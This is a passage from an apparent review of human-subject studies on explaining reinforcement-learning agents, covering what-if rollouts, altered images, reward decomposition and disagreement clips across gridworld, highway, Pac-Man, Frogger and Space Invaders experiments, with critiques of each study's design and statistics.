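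The group with the Q-values is the most useful comparison for what-if rollouts. Its members saw where the agent would have gone, but no explanation of what was wrong with that route. Of these 21 people, 14 succeeded, compared with 11 of the 20 who saw no routes. The experiment was too small to show whether the foil route helps on its own. From the sentence, however, people learned which objects the agent avoids, which was almost exactly what they needed for the next round.

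### A picture at the end of a hidden rollout

Like GANterfactual-RL, *RACCER* shows a still image of an altered situation in which the agent would act differently. It finds that situation by searching through simulated sequences of moves from the present state, rather than generating it directly. The image is therefore the last frame of a short what-if rollout, but participants in the study did not see the moves before it or anything after it.

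Many sequences may lead to a suitable state, and the method prefers the one with the lowest value of

L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of moves, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would make those moves. S is the share of simulated attempts after which the agent does not take the foil action. The other three letters are weights, and γ here is not the discount factor. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the longest permitted sequence is 20 moves. A sequence of two moves then has R = 0.1. If the agent would make those moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, then F = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the agent does not take the foil action after one attempt in ten, then S = 0.1 and the total is 0.8.

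F keeps the explanation consistent with what the agent usually does. For example, an agent might need a key to open a door and prefer the blue key to the red one. It may be true that the agent would go to the door if it had the red key, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that it tends to collect red keys.

The study used a small board on which the agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the line of fire, and the agent can chop them down or go around them. After attention checks, 63 people remained in the group that saw explanations from *RACCER* and 58 in the group that saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL. Participants studied two agents in turn. Each explained situation came with two altered versions, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. When later tested without explanations, the *RACCER* group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly and the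 other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185 in a one-sided test).

The competing explanations were poor, though. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images from video games. In a separate check on this board, the agent would have taken the stated action in only 58% of the situations GANterfactual-RL generated, compared with all of *RACCER*'s. The researchers removed impossible boards before the study, but they don't mention removing these false examples. If many remained, the 5-point gap is partly due to wrong examples misleading participants. The study also had no group without altered pictures. Everyone saw ten of each agent's real choices, and those alone might have produced most of the correct predictions.

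Participants in the study who could predict three actions out of four had still learned very little about what the agents were trying to do, so a high prediction score may not show that someone understands an agent's goals. One agent took longer routes to avoid the high cost of chopping down walls, while the other prioritized finishing quickly whatever the cost. Participants had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to save time. The *RACCER* group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

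### Whether the contrast itself helps

Much of the case for what-if explanations is based on how people explain things to each other. They usually say why one thing happened rather than another, and leave out what the two have in common. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such contrastive explanations make an agent's policy easier to understand.

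In one experiment, decision trees described policies for moving through a 20 × 20 maze. These trees are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the agent's position and the obstacles beside it. In a complete tree, every branch ends in an action. A contrastive tree gives the agent's action only where it differs from that of a fictional player called Alice, and its other branches end in "same as Alice". Participants had to memorise Alice's rule beforehand: move up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise move down, and stay put if something is in the way.

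A contrastive tree can be much shorter if the agent mostly behaves like Alice, so the researchers varied the sizes of both trees. Small trees had 4 or 5 endings and large ones had 9 or 10. The analysis covered 51 people, who each predicted the agent's action in eight situations while looking at the tree.

| Size of the trees | Right with complete tree | Right with contrastive tree | Significant advantage for complete tree |
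|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | felt easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | faster, felt easier |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | faster |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | none |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Participants answered faster with complete trees, or found the task easier, whenever the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, the two did about equally well. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that having to keep Alice's rule in mind cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation. The task was demanding enough that 36 of the original 87 participants failed the practice questions twice and were excluded.

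These results do not transfer directly to rollouts. Participants could consult the tree while they answered, as in *ReShap*, so the study tested how well they could read it rather than what they had learned. The policies were randomly generated rules, so people had no goal to reason from. A what-if rollout also shows the foil on screen, so people have nothing like Alice's rule to memorise.

The experiment undermines the idea that contrasts help simply because people are used to them. In conversation, a contrast saves effort because the speaker can leave things out. A what-if rollout adds a second full video, and the viewer still has to find the difference that matters. None of these prediction experiments compared a rollout of the agent's chosen action alone with the same rollout beside a foil, so they cannot show whether the second video is worth the extra effort.

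## Experiments in which people infer the agent's goal

A person who knows an agent's goal can predict its behaviour in situations that no explanation has covered. In the muddy gridworld, someone who has worked out that mud is penalised as much as five extra moves can predict that, on a new board, the agent will go around the mud if the detour adds four moves but walk through it if the detour adds six. Having seen the agent go up from one particular square would not be enough to predict either choice. Towers and colleagues chose goal inference over next-action questions for a similar reason, since training maximises an agent's total reward over a whole run, not the reward from its next move.

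Goal inference is still an indirect test of forecasting. To predict an agent's behaviour from its goal, a person must also know how the environment works and how good the agent is at pursuing the goal. In the experiment by Frost and colleagues, the agents failed from most rooms, so a person who knew their goal and expected them to reach it would have forecast the wrong ending for those rooms. Participants in the main goal experiments did not have to predict what the agent would do next.

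### Two futures on a highway

Only one of these experiments, the highway study by Amitai and colleagues, uses what-if rollouts. Their method is called COViz. The agent drives a green car among blue ones and can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. The highway has no finish line, so agents with different rewards can drive in very different but sensible ways.

COViz chooses the foil, or alternative action, for participants. It takes the action with the second-highest Q-value, on the assumption that the most likely alternative is also the most informative. It forces that action once, lets the policy resume for seven steps, and shows both futures in one video. The green car shows what the agent did. A red rectangle shows where the foil would have taken the car, starting around it and moving away as the two futures diverge.

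The program builds such a pair at every step of 200 simulated drives, which is far more than anyone could watch. It therefore ranks the states and keeps four for each agent. The rank depends on the two end states:

importance(s) = |V(end of the chosen rollout) − V(end of the foil rollout)|

V is the value of a state, the total future reward expected if the agent follows its policy from there. Amitai and colleagues describe the difference as an estimate of how much reward the agent would lose by following the foil. The estimate is rough because it leaves out rewards collected during the rollout. In the muddy gridworld with k = 4, both rollouts end at the goal, where there is no more reward to earn, so the importance of the starting square is 0 even though the agent loses 3 points by going through the mud. This omission matters less on a highway without a finish line, but even there the estimate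 would not count a short burst of lane changes early in the rollout.

The researchers trained three agents, all of which lost 3 points for a crash:

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Participants watched an agent in four situations selected for that agent and then compared its rewards in pairs. For example, they judged whether the car was rewarded more for high speed or for changing lanes. They could return to the explanations while answering. In study 1, each person saw one type of explanation for all three agents, and 115 people remained after the researchers excluded those who rushed or failed an attention question. In study 2, 49 people saw a different type of explanation for each agent. The table gives the average share of comparisons that participants got right.

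| Explanation | What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | the agent's own driving | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | the chosen future and the foil future | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | bars for the chosen action | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both together | the COViz video, with bars for both actions | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination of COViz and reward decomposition did significantly better than every other condition in both studies. COViz alone and reward decomposition alone did not differ significantly, although reward decomposition did slightly better each time.

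The most useful comparison for what-if rollouts is between COViz and the summary, because both groups watched the agent drive but only the COViz group saw the foil. The COViz group scored 0.11 higher, which is about one more right answer out of nine (three pairs of rewards for each of three agents). Amitai and colleagues report a significant advantage over the summary only for the combination, so the foil's contribution on its own is uncertain.

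### What guessing would score

These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear how many possible answers each question had. The sample question names two rewards, which suggests that guessing would score 0.5. Amitai and colleagues also write that some explanations were less useful than a coin toss when the clips showed uninformative moments. Yet they describe COViz and reward decomposition, which scored 0.42 and 0.45, as better than random.

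Earlier work by the same group suggests that participants chose among three answers. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) describes the same method under another name and reports that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with the same three sets of highway rewards and a fourth agent. Screenshots from the Pac-Man version of that survey include the option "Cares about both the same". With three options, random guessing gives 0.33, so the claim that COViz and the bars beat chance makes sense. The summary group, at 0.31, did no better than guessing.

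A chance level of one third makes the scores look better than they are, though. Each of the three agents had three different rewards, so "indifferent" was never the right answer. A person who ignored that option and tossed a coin between the other two would have scored 0.5 on average. Neither COViz nor the bars reached that level in either study, and the combination did. (In the 2022 experiment, the fourth agent earned nothing for speed or for changing lanes, so for that pair indifference was correct.)

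Scores below 50% could mean that people often chose "indifferent", or that what they saw pointed them to the wrong reward. Some evidence suggests that driving footage can mislead. In the 2022 experiment, Septon and colleagues asked about an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, like agent 2 above. People who watched randomly sampled clips got 18% of the answers about it right, and people who watched clips of important moments got 26% right. This is probably because a fast car has to change lanes to overtake, and viewers notice the lane changes more than the speed. Amitai and colleagues found a similar difficulty with the reward for driving in the right-most lane, which a car can reach only by changing lanes. The combination helped most with an agent for which this reward was hard to separate from the reward for changing lanes.

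### Why the bars did not give the answer away

Septon and colleagues asked participants to compare an agent's rewards and found that reward-decomposition bars worked better than ordinary footage. They suspected that the task favored the bars, which display expected rewards side by side. Even so, participants who saw only the bars got fewer than half the comparisons right.

One possible reason is that a bar shows the total the agent expects to collect from a reward, which depends on how often the agent can collect it. Suppose traffic lets agent 3 change lanes only every fourth step, and it spends half its time in the right-most lane. Per step, it averages 8 ÷ 4 = 2 points from changing lanes and 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 from the right-most lane. The bar for the right-most lane would then be taller, although a lane change earns more points than a step in that lane. Septon and colleagues encountered this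 problem in Pac-Man, where ordinary pills are worth little but so numerous that they dominated one agent's play. They determined each Pac-Man agent's preferences by watching full games and reading its Q-values, whereas they took the highway agents' preferences directly from the rewards.

Viewers can correct a misreading of the bars by seeing in the video how often the agent does something, and they can use the bars to judge which of two visible habits is worth more. This could explain why the combination did so much better. One participant wrote that the two explanations helped together but were confusing separately. However, according to Amitai and colleagues' description, people who saw only bars got them for the chosen action, while the combined display also had bars for the foil. Some of the improvement may come from that second set of bars, and a group that saw both sets without a video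 would have shown how much.

In study 2, participants also always saw the combination last, after practising on two other agents. Study 1 did not have this problem, and its score was nearly the same, so practice probably explains little of the gain.

The combined explanation helped participants most, but in study 2, 26 of the 49 participants (53%) ranked it last, while 28 (57%) ranked COViz first. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination was too much to take in at once, and one participant called it too confusing. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction.

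### When one forced action changes little

COViz forces a single action, which an agent can often undo immediately. For example, agent 1 earns 8 points for each step in the right-most lane, so if the program forces it one lane to the left, it will steer back as soon as there is a gap. In the video, the red rectangle separates from the green car for a step or two, then follows almost the same route for the rest of the clip.

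Amitai and colleagues tried a common rule for strategy summaries, which picks states with a wide gap between Q-values. In these states the foil has a much lower expected return than the agent's own choice, so the agent has a strong incentive to return to its original path. The rule therefore selected states where the two rollouts were nearly identical, so they rank states by where the rollouts end instead.

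A quick return to the right-most lane is a clue to the agent's goal, but viewers may miss it in a video where little seems to happen. Ranking by end states removes many such clips and favours situations from which the agent does not easily recover, perhaps because another car has closed the gap. The four clips that participants saw were therefore chosen so that the foil action would make a difference. When the researchers repeated the study with states sampled from ordinary driving, the explanations worked about equally well for informative states. For less informative states, participants who saw only COViz or only the bars did worse than a coin toss, and only those who saw both did better.

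How much a single forced step changes the outcome depends on the environment. In a gridworld with a trap, it can end the run. For environments like the highway, Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing several alternative actions in a row. The foil policies of van der Waa and colleagues do something similar by giving the alternative a bonus for several steps. Nobody has tested whether either approach makes an agent's goal easier to infer from a video.

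### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

The highway agents all had the same three goals, weighted differently. Towers and colleagues instead gave each agent a separate goal, chosen to produce visibly different behaviour. They used Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. Eating one of the four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, during which the player can eat them.

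One agent earned a point for every dot. Another earned a point for each energy pill and each blue ghost. A third earned half a point for every moment it stayed alive, and a fourth lost half a point for every such moment, which trained it to die quickly. The researchers included this last goal to test whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

For each of 20 game frames, the researchers generated explanations of what each of the four agents would do. Because every frame appeared with every agent, participants could not infer the goal from the frame alone. The 100 participants answered four questions for each type of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type.

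| Explanation | What participants saw | Right answers | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved clip | a video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected-reward timeline | a chart and a short text | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | one line of text | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | a frame with highlights | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | | 25% | about 5 |

The clips were the only explanation that worked for every goal. They were recordings of moments in the agent's training similar to the frame in the question, not what-if rollouts or other simulations from that frame.

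Like the earlier survey of retrieved clips, the study included no random clips for comparison, so the search for a similar frame may have added little. An agent's goal stays the same throughout the game, so any few seconds of its play might have been as informative. However, people in the highway study who saw only the agent's own driving scored no better than guessing, which suggests that not all footage is enough. Footage probably reveals a goal when the possible goals lead to different behaviour, as Towers and colleagues ensured, and fails when the behaviour required for one reward also earns another.

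Even in Ms. Pac-Man, accuracy was lower where goals overlapped. When shown clips, people correctly identified the agent whose goal was to eat energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent whose goal was to eat dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent's goal for pills and ghosts (46 answers) more often than they identified it correctly (41). Any agent moving through the maze eats dots, whatever its goal, so people may not have realised that eating them was this agent's goal.

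The agent whose goal was to die got 45 correct answers, while 28 people thought it was pursuing pills and ghosts and 21 thought it was trying to survive. Towers's thesis describes behaviour that fits both mistakes. The agent normally moves towards ghosts, which can look like hunting. When the ghosts are blue, touching them no longer kills the agent, so it avoids them, which can look like caution.

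With text that named the next action, people recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 23%, slightly below chance. Much of this success came from how often participants chose survival. They gave that answer 144 times out of 400, so they would have been right 36% of the time for that agent even if the text had told them nothing. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe that an agent is trying to survive or eat dots. They also found that right answers with this text tended to take longer than wrong ones, and suggest that some people worked out how the action might serve each goal. The same comparison for the other three explanations found no difference.

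With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For the agent whose goal was to die, for example, 37 people chose eating dots. Towers and colleagues think a saliency map helps only if the network relies on the parts of the picture that the viewer thinks matter for a goal. Otherwise, people will consistently make the same mistake, which can push accuracy below chance.

Some weaknesses in the study could have lowered all the scores. It had no attention checks after the opening questions, and some participants reported that the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals. The best participant got 9 of the 16 questions right and the worst got 1.

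### Putting expected rewards on a timeline

The timelines came from temporal reward decomposition, which Towers developed in his thesis. This method divides a Q-value by when the rewards should arrive instead of by their type. In the muddy gridworld, the agent's two options look like this:

- going up: −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 (total 5)
- going right: −6, −1, +9 (total 2)

A Q-value contains only the total discounted reward, so two very different options can have similar Q-values. In an example from the thesis, one path gives 4 points on the fifth move, and the other gives 1 point on each of the second to fifth moves. With a discount factor of 0.95, their values are 3.26 and 3.52.

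To recover the timeline, Towers writes the Q-value as a sum of separate predictions:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N] + everything later

A normal network outputs only the sum of expected future rewards. Towers changes the network to output each of the next N expected rewards separately, plus one last term for the remainder. Training reduces mismatches between the agent's predictions at consecutive steps. For example, if the agent expects a point in five steps, then after one step it should expect that point in four. In tests on three Atari games, retrained agents scored close to the original agents.

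In the goal experiment, participants saw a chart of the next 40 expected rewards. Understanding such a chart requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so a language model also turned the numbers into a short description. For example, the description might say that the agent expects a reward in five steps and another in eight.

The rewards for the four Ms. Pac-Man goals should produce easily distinguishable timelines:

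| Goal | How the agent earns or loses points | Expected timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | a peak every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each | a peak every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 at each step | a steady line above zero |
| Lose a life | −0.5 at each step | a line below zero until it dies |

Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three only about 30% of the time on average. Towers and colleagues point out that people can recognise the first goal without understanding the pattern, because it is the only one with negative rewards. To tell the others apart, a person has to know how often each goal gives a reward and match that to the peaks.

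The timeline is therefore a more complete record of the agent's expectations than a five-second clip, but it was much less useful to these participants. They could recognise ghost-hunting when they saw it but had no similar experience of how it looks as a series of numbers. Developers who write reward functions might do better with the timeline. Towers and colleagues designed the task to resemble debugging but recruited members of the public.

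### Altered pictures of Pac-Man

*GANterfactual-RL* illustrates the use of altered still images with the example of an agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. The agent might be avoiding a ghost, or it might not have found the path. In the altered image, the ghost is gone and the agent heads for the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

The method sorts tens or hundreds of thousands of game frames into categories by the action that the agent took in each. It then trains a generator to turn a frame from one category into a frame from another, much as other image software turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. A second network checks whether the result looks like a real frame and belongs in the new action's category. To stop the generator from changing more than it needs to, the training also requires that converting the frame back restores the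 original.

The study used three agents and had 81 participants after exclusions. One agent learned from the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most points, another earned rewards only for power pills (the energy pills of the previous experiment), and the third earned a point for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five frames with the action the agent took. The 30 people in the control group saw only these. Another 23 also had a slider under each frame that gradually turned it into the altered version. The remaining 28 had the same slider, but with images from an older generator that researchers had first tested on Space Invaders agents.

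Participants then chose up to two objects from a list of six as the most important to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and could include Pac-Man without penalty. Random choices would average between 0.2 and 0.5 points out of 3, depending on how many objects a person chose. The control group, which saw no pictures, averaged 0.8, the group with the older pictures 1.18, and the group with the new pictures 1.65. The group with the new pictures scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older pictures (p = 0.038).

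These gains are larger than the quality of the generated frames would suggest. When the researchers fed the frames back to the Pac-Man agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases with the new method and 20% to 28% with the older one. Many of the frames were therefore probably wrong about what the agent would do. They may still have helped by drawing attention to the objects that changed, which is enough to answer a question about which object matters but not to predict an action.

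The same participants also did a task closer to forecasting. They saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. The altered pictures did not help with this task. If anything, the group that saw them did slightly worse than the control group, although it had understood the strategies better.

The agents' actual results over 50 games show why the right goal can lead to the wrong forecast:

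| Agent | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Survival | 944 | 6,490 |

The surviving agent lasted about nine times as long as the others and scored the least. The researchers note that people often assume surviving longer earns more points, whereas an aggressive agent can earn very large rewards by eating blue ghosts. A participant could therefore correctly conclude that an agent avoids ghosts and still choose it to score points. Participants had all played the game and passed a quiz on its rules beforehand, but they evidently had not learned how much each strategy earns.

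## Experiments in which people find faulty agents or causes of failure

In the Pac-Man experiment, people learned the agents' goals but still chose the wrong agent to play for them. Choosing the better of two agents is one of three tasks close to a developer's work on which researchers have tested explanations. The other two are identifying which of two agents is faulty and naming what made an agent fail. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. A viewer can see that one car drives worse than another without knowing why, and can work out why a robot failed in one kitchen without being able to predict what it will do in the next.

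### Two agents that part ways

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a strategy summary of each. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two competent agents often treat the same moments as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ everywhere else. If the summaries cover different situations, the viewer doesn't know what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

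The DISAGREEMENTS method runs one agent through the game and checks at every step what a second agent would do. When the two choose different actions, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps. The program records this path, then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement, and it follows the first agent until they disagree again. Viewers see both agents on one screen, first together and then apart. The second agent's path is a what-if rollout for the first agent, and the foil is the second agent's whole policy.

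There are usually too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them by where the two paths end. It first divides each agent's Q-values by the largest one that agent has, ignoring signs, because the two agents may use different scales. The value of a state is then the sum of the two agents' estimates:

importance = |V(end of first agent's path) − V(end of second agent's path)|, where V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s)

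In the muddy gridworld, a rival that loses only 1 point for mud would walk straight through it. The two agents choose different moves from the starting square. After two steps, the rival is one move from the goal, in a state worth 9 to both agents. The cautious agent is three moves away, in a state worth 7. The largest Q-value is 9, so the rescaled values are 1 and 0.78, and the importance is 2 − 1.56 = 0.44. A viewer would see the rival ahead. The formula leaves out the points the rival lost in the mud, just as COViz leaves out rewards collected along the way.

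Amitai and Amir also considered ranking disagreements by how much more each agent valued its own action than the other agent's. But two agents can each rate the other's action as very bad and still reach the same state a few steps later, with neither worse off, so a clip of that disagreement would teach the viewer very little.

The study tested the method with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road, then jumps between logs to cross a river. All three agents played decently. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a limited view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants chose the better player in every pair. One group watched a separate summary of each agent, made with HIGHLIGHTS, a standard algorithm for strategy summaries. The other group watched clips of the agents disagreeing. Both groups saw ten clips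 per pair.

People who saw the disagreements were significantly more likely to choose correctly for all three pairs. The p-values are about 0.00002 for the two pairs that include the expert (the paper prints 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, presumably meaning 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵) and 0.018 for the two weaker agents. With about 37 people in each group, these p-values correspond to large effects: gaps of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points for the pairs that include the expert and about 25 points for the two weaker agents.

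The participants' written reasons help explain these results. Many who saw separate summaries thought the expert was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the frog hopping between logs with no obvious plan. Viewers could not tell from that clip whether a better player would have acted differently. One participant in the other group wrote that the expert was "pushing ahead further", which a viewer can see only when both frogs start from the same place.

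The method did less well in a second experiment, on the simulated highway. The agents differed in what they were rewarded for rather than in skill: one was rewarded for speed and open road ahead, one for distance from other cars, and one for speed and driving in the right-most lane. The 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and said which of two agents gave more priority to a given trait. The disagreement clips did significantly better for one pair (p = 0.014), but mostly by luck, because the separate summary of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-most lane, where the other agent was rewarded for driving. For the other pair, the disagreement clips did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. They happened to show an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it look careless about keeping its distance.

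The method probably worked better for Frogger because a frog that gets further in five steps is usually the better player, and participants could see which frog got further. The highway has no finish line, so being ahead is a weak sign of skill. The Frogger experiment can't show whether people benefited from seeing both agents start from the same state or from a ranking that picks moments when one agent ends up much better off. A group that watched both agents from randomly chosen states would have helped to settle this. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure for collecting disagreements, so the answer matters for more than one method.

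### A ship the agent cannot see

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* tests whether people can recognise a faulty agent in Space Invaders, where the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. The researchers masked the part of the screen containing the ship, so the flawed agent's input never showed its own position. This agent needed much more training than the normal agent but reached almost the same average score.

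The researchers had first tried agents with other blind spots. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, which would be easy to notice. An agent that couldn't see the barriers learned where they were and played as usual. An agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding.

The explanations were altered still images, made by several neural networks. An encoder compresses a game frame into 16 numbers and is trained to leave out information that would reveal the agent's action. A generator then redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers carry little information about the action, the generator depends on the probabilities for it, so changing the probabilities changes the picture.

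To choose the new probabilities, the program starts from the agent's internal representation of the frame, z₀, and searches for a nearby point z at which the foil action a′ is more likely:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

Here π(z, a′) is the probability that the agent takes the foil action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the foil action becomes more likely. The search runs in a compressed version of the agent's representation, where a small step is less likely to produce a meaningless result.

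The procedure never tests how the agent responds to the finished picture. *GANterfactual-RL* later ran this test on the same two agents and reports that the pictures produced the intended action only 18% of the time for the normal agent and 17% for the flawed one. Space Invaders has six actions, so this is about as good as picking one at random. The test was a little unfair because the agents expect four successive frames and received four copies of one picture, but the newer method's pictures produced the intended action 70% and 53% of the time under the same conditions.

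Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part. They played the game for five minutes, then watched each of the two agents play a full game. They were asked which agent had a malfunction and which of four objects it failed to see, and could answer the first question by saying they couldn't tell. They then studied 20 explained frames, ten from each agent. Half the participants saw each frame beside a generated picture. The others saw it beside a real frame, which a program had retrieved from 25 million stored frames as the closest match in which the agent had acted differently. In both cases, highlights marked the differences. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to, looked at a tally of their ticks, and answered the original questions again.

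| Pictures | Right agent before | Right agent after | Exact flaw before | Exact flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Retrieved | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Comparing the two groups after the explanations is more informative than comparing each group before and after, because both groups had done the same ticking and tallying. After the explanations, 27 of 30 people were correct with generated pictures and 14 of 30 with retrieved ones, a difference of 43 percentage points (95% range about 22 to 64). Fewer people in the retrieved group were correct after the explanations than before, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14). These results contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that both kinds of picture significantly improved detection.

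Of the 36 people who picked the right agent from ordinary videos alone, none identified its flaw, an inability to see its own ship. Guessing among the four objects would have produced about nine correct answers. It probably didn't occur to these people that an agent could play well without knowing where it was.

The generated pictures exposed the flaw, even though anyone using them to predict the agent's next action would have been wrong most of the time. For the flawed agent, the ship never moved in any of them, while other things on the screen did. *GANterfactual-RL* suggests that the older method is good at leaving unchanged whatever doesn't affect the agent's action, which is all a viewer needs to find a blind spot. The retrieved frames were perfectly accurate but differed from the original in many ways at once. Aliens had appeared or vanished, or a new game had begun, and in some frames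 the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

The researchers' tuning may have made the task easier. To produce visible changes in the flawed agent's pictures, they raised the setting that controls how strongly training removes action information from the 16 numbers from its usual value of 50 to 100. Someone who didn't yet know which agent was flawed could not have tuned the pictures this way, and the tuning may have caused some of the contrast that participants noticed between the two agents.

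### Searching for a trigger

A fixed set of clips may not include the case a person needs to test a suspected fault. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2023) lets people request clips by choosing from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, with the road ahead clearing at some point along the way. The program translates the request into temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until", and searches a library of recorded drives for matching clips. The clips show the agent's real behaviour, with no foil for comparison.

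The highway version allows 30,000 different requests, and people without training in logic could use it. In a first study, 38 of them matched requests to clips and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of their answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

For the fault-finding study, the researchers joined two policies into one agent. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to crash. The 13 participants, all graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, had to identify what triggered the switch. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five browsed a sequence of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

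All participants first watched two clips that contained the trigger and wrote down one or more hypotheses, then tested them with the system they had. They earned 3 points for naming the exact trigger, 1 for a partly right answer and 0 for an unrelated one. In the first stage, they could also earn 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several hypotheses.

| System | People | Average score before searching | Average score after searching | Named the exact trigger at the end |
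|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The samples are too small to establish much. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would still occur about three times in ten. The groups also differed before they began to search. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users already had the right trigger among their hypotheses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users, so the ASQ-IT group had more room to improve and less room to get worse. Three of those four HIGHLIGHTS users then replaced the right answer with a broader one that was only partly right.

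ASQ-IT users could test their guesses about the fault, while HIGHLIGHTS users could only keep watching clips. One ASQ-IT user suspected the exact trigger and asked for clips of it, which showed the car starting to lose control. The same user then asked for clips with the car above another in any lane, to see whether the lane mattered, and also checked whether lane 2 was enough by itself. One HIGHLIGHTS user complained that a hundred more clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the user needed a way to refute the idea.

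Even ASQ-IT couldn't always provide a useful clip. One request for clips in any lane returned mostly clips in lane 2, and the user had to narrow it further. A clip library contains only what the agent happened to do. Neither group had a tool for running what-if rollouts from a chosen starting state, which could fill this gap by putting the car above another one in lane 3 and letting its policy drive. Frost and colleagues did something similar when they sent their agent into unfamiliar rooms.

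Amitai and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, which resulted from interviewing each participant throughout the task. The interviewer was one of the researchers and may have influenced what people tried. The researchers also point out that they tested one environment and one kind of task, with people who had some technical training.

### Pictures of the world the agent expected

A user who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. To do so, they need to know what surroundings would have led it to take the action they wanted. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot that fails to do its job because a pallet is the wrong colour. A user who learns this can swap the pallet.

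The method answers this question with two models. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, but the user wanted the foil action a′.

1. The forward world model takes s and a′ and predicts the state that would have followed, s′ₙₑₓₜ.
2. The reverse world model takes s′ₙₑₓₜ and a′ and predicts the state that should have come before, s′.
3. The user sees a picture of s′, as the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted.

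The forward model comes from DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains the agent's policy with it. To train the reverse model, the researchers take the same recorded experience, remove the rewards, reverse the order of events and pair each image with the action that led to it, so that the model learns to predict the earlier image.

If both models were perfect, taking a′ forwards and then backwards could lead straight back to the starting state, because s is by definition a state from which a′ leads to s′ₙₑₓₜ. The picture differs from reality only to the extent that the models do. Suppose an agent has always trained in a kitchen with the stove by the door, and someone then moves the stove. The models were trained only on the old layout, so they produce a picture with the stove by the door, which shows the user what the agent expected. In the muddy gridworld, nothing has changed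 since training, so a user who asked "why didn't it go right?" would get a picture of the same board.

The claim that the agent would have chosen a′ in the pictured state also needs checking, and Singh and colleagues report no such check. The reverse model learns which states came before each action during training, including actions that the agent tried while it was still learning and would no longer choose.

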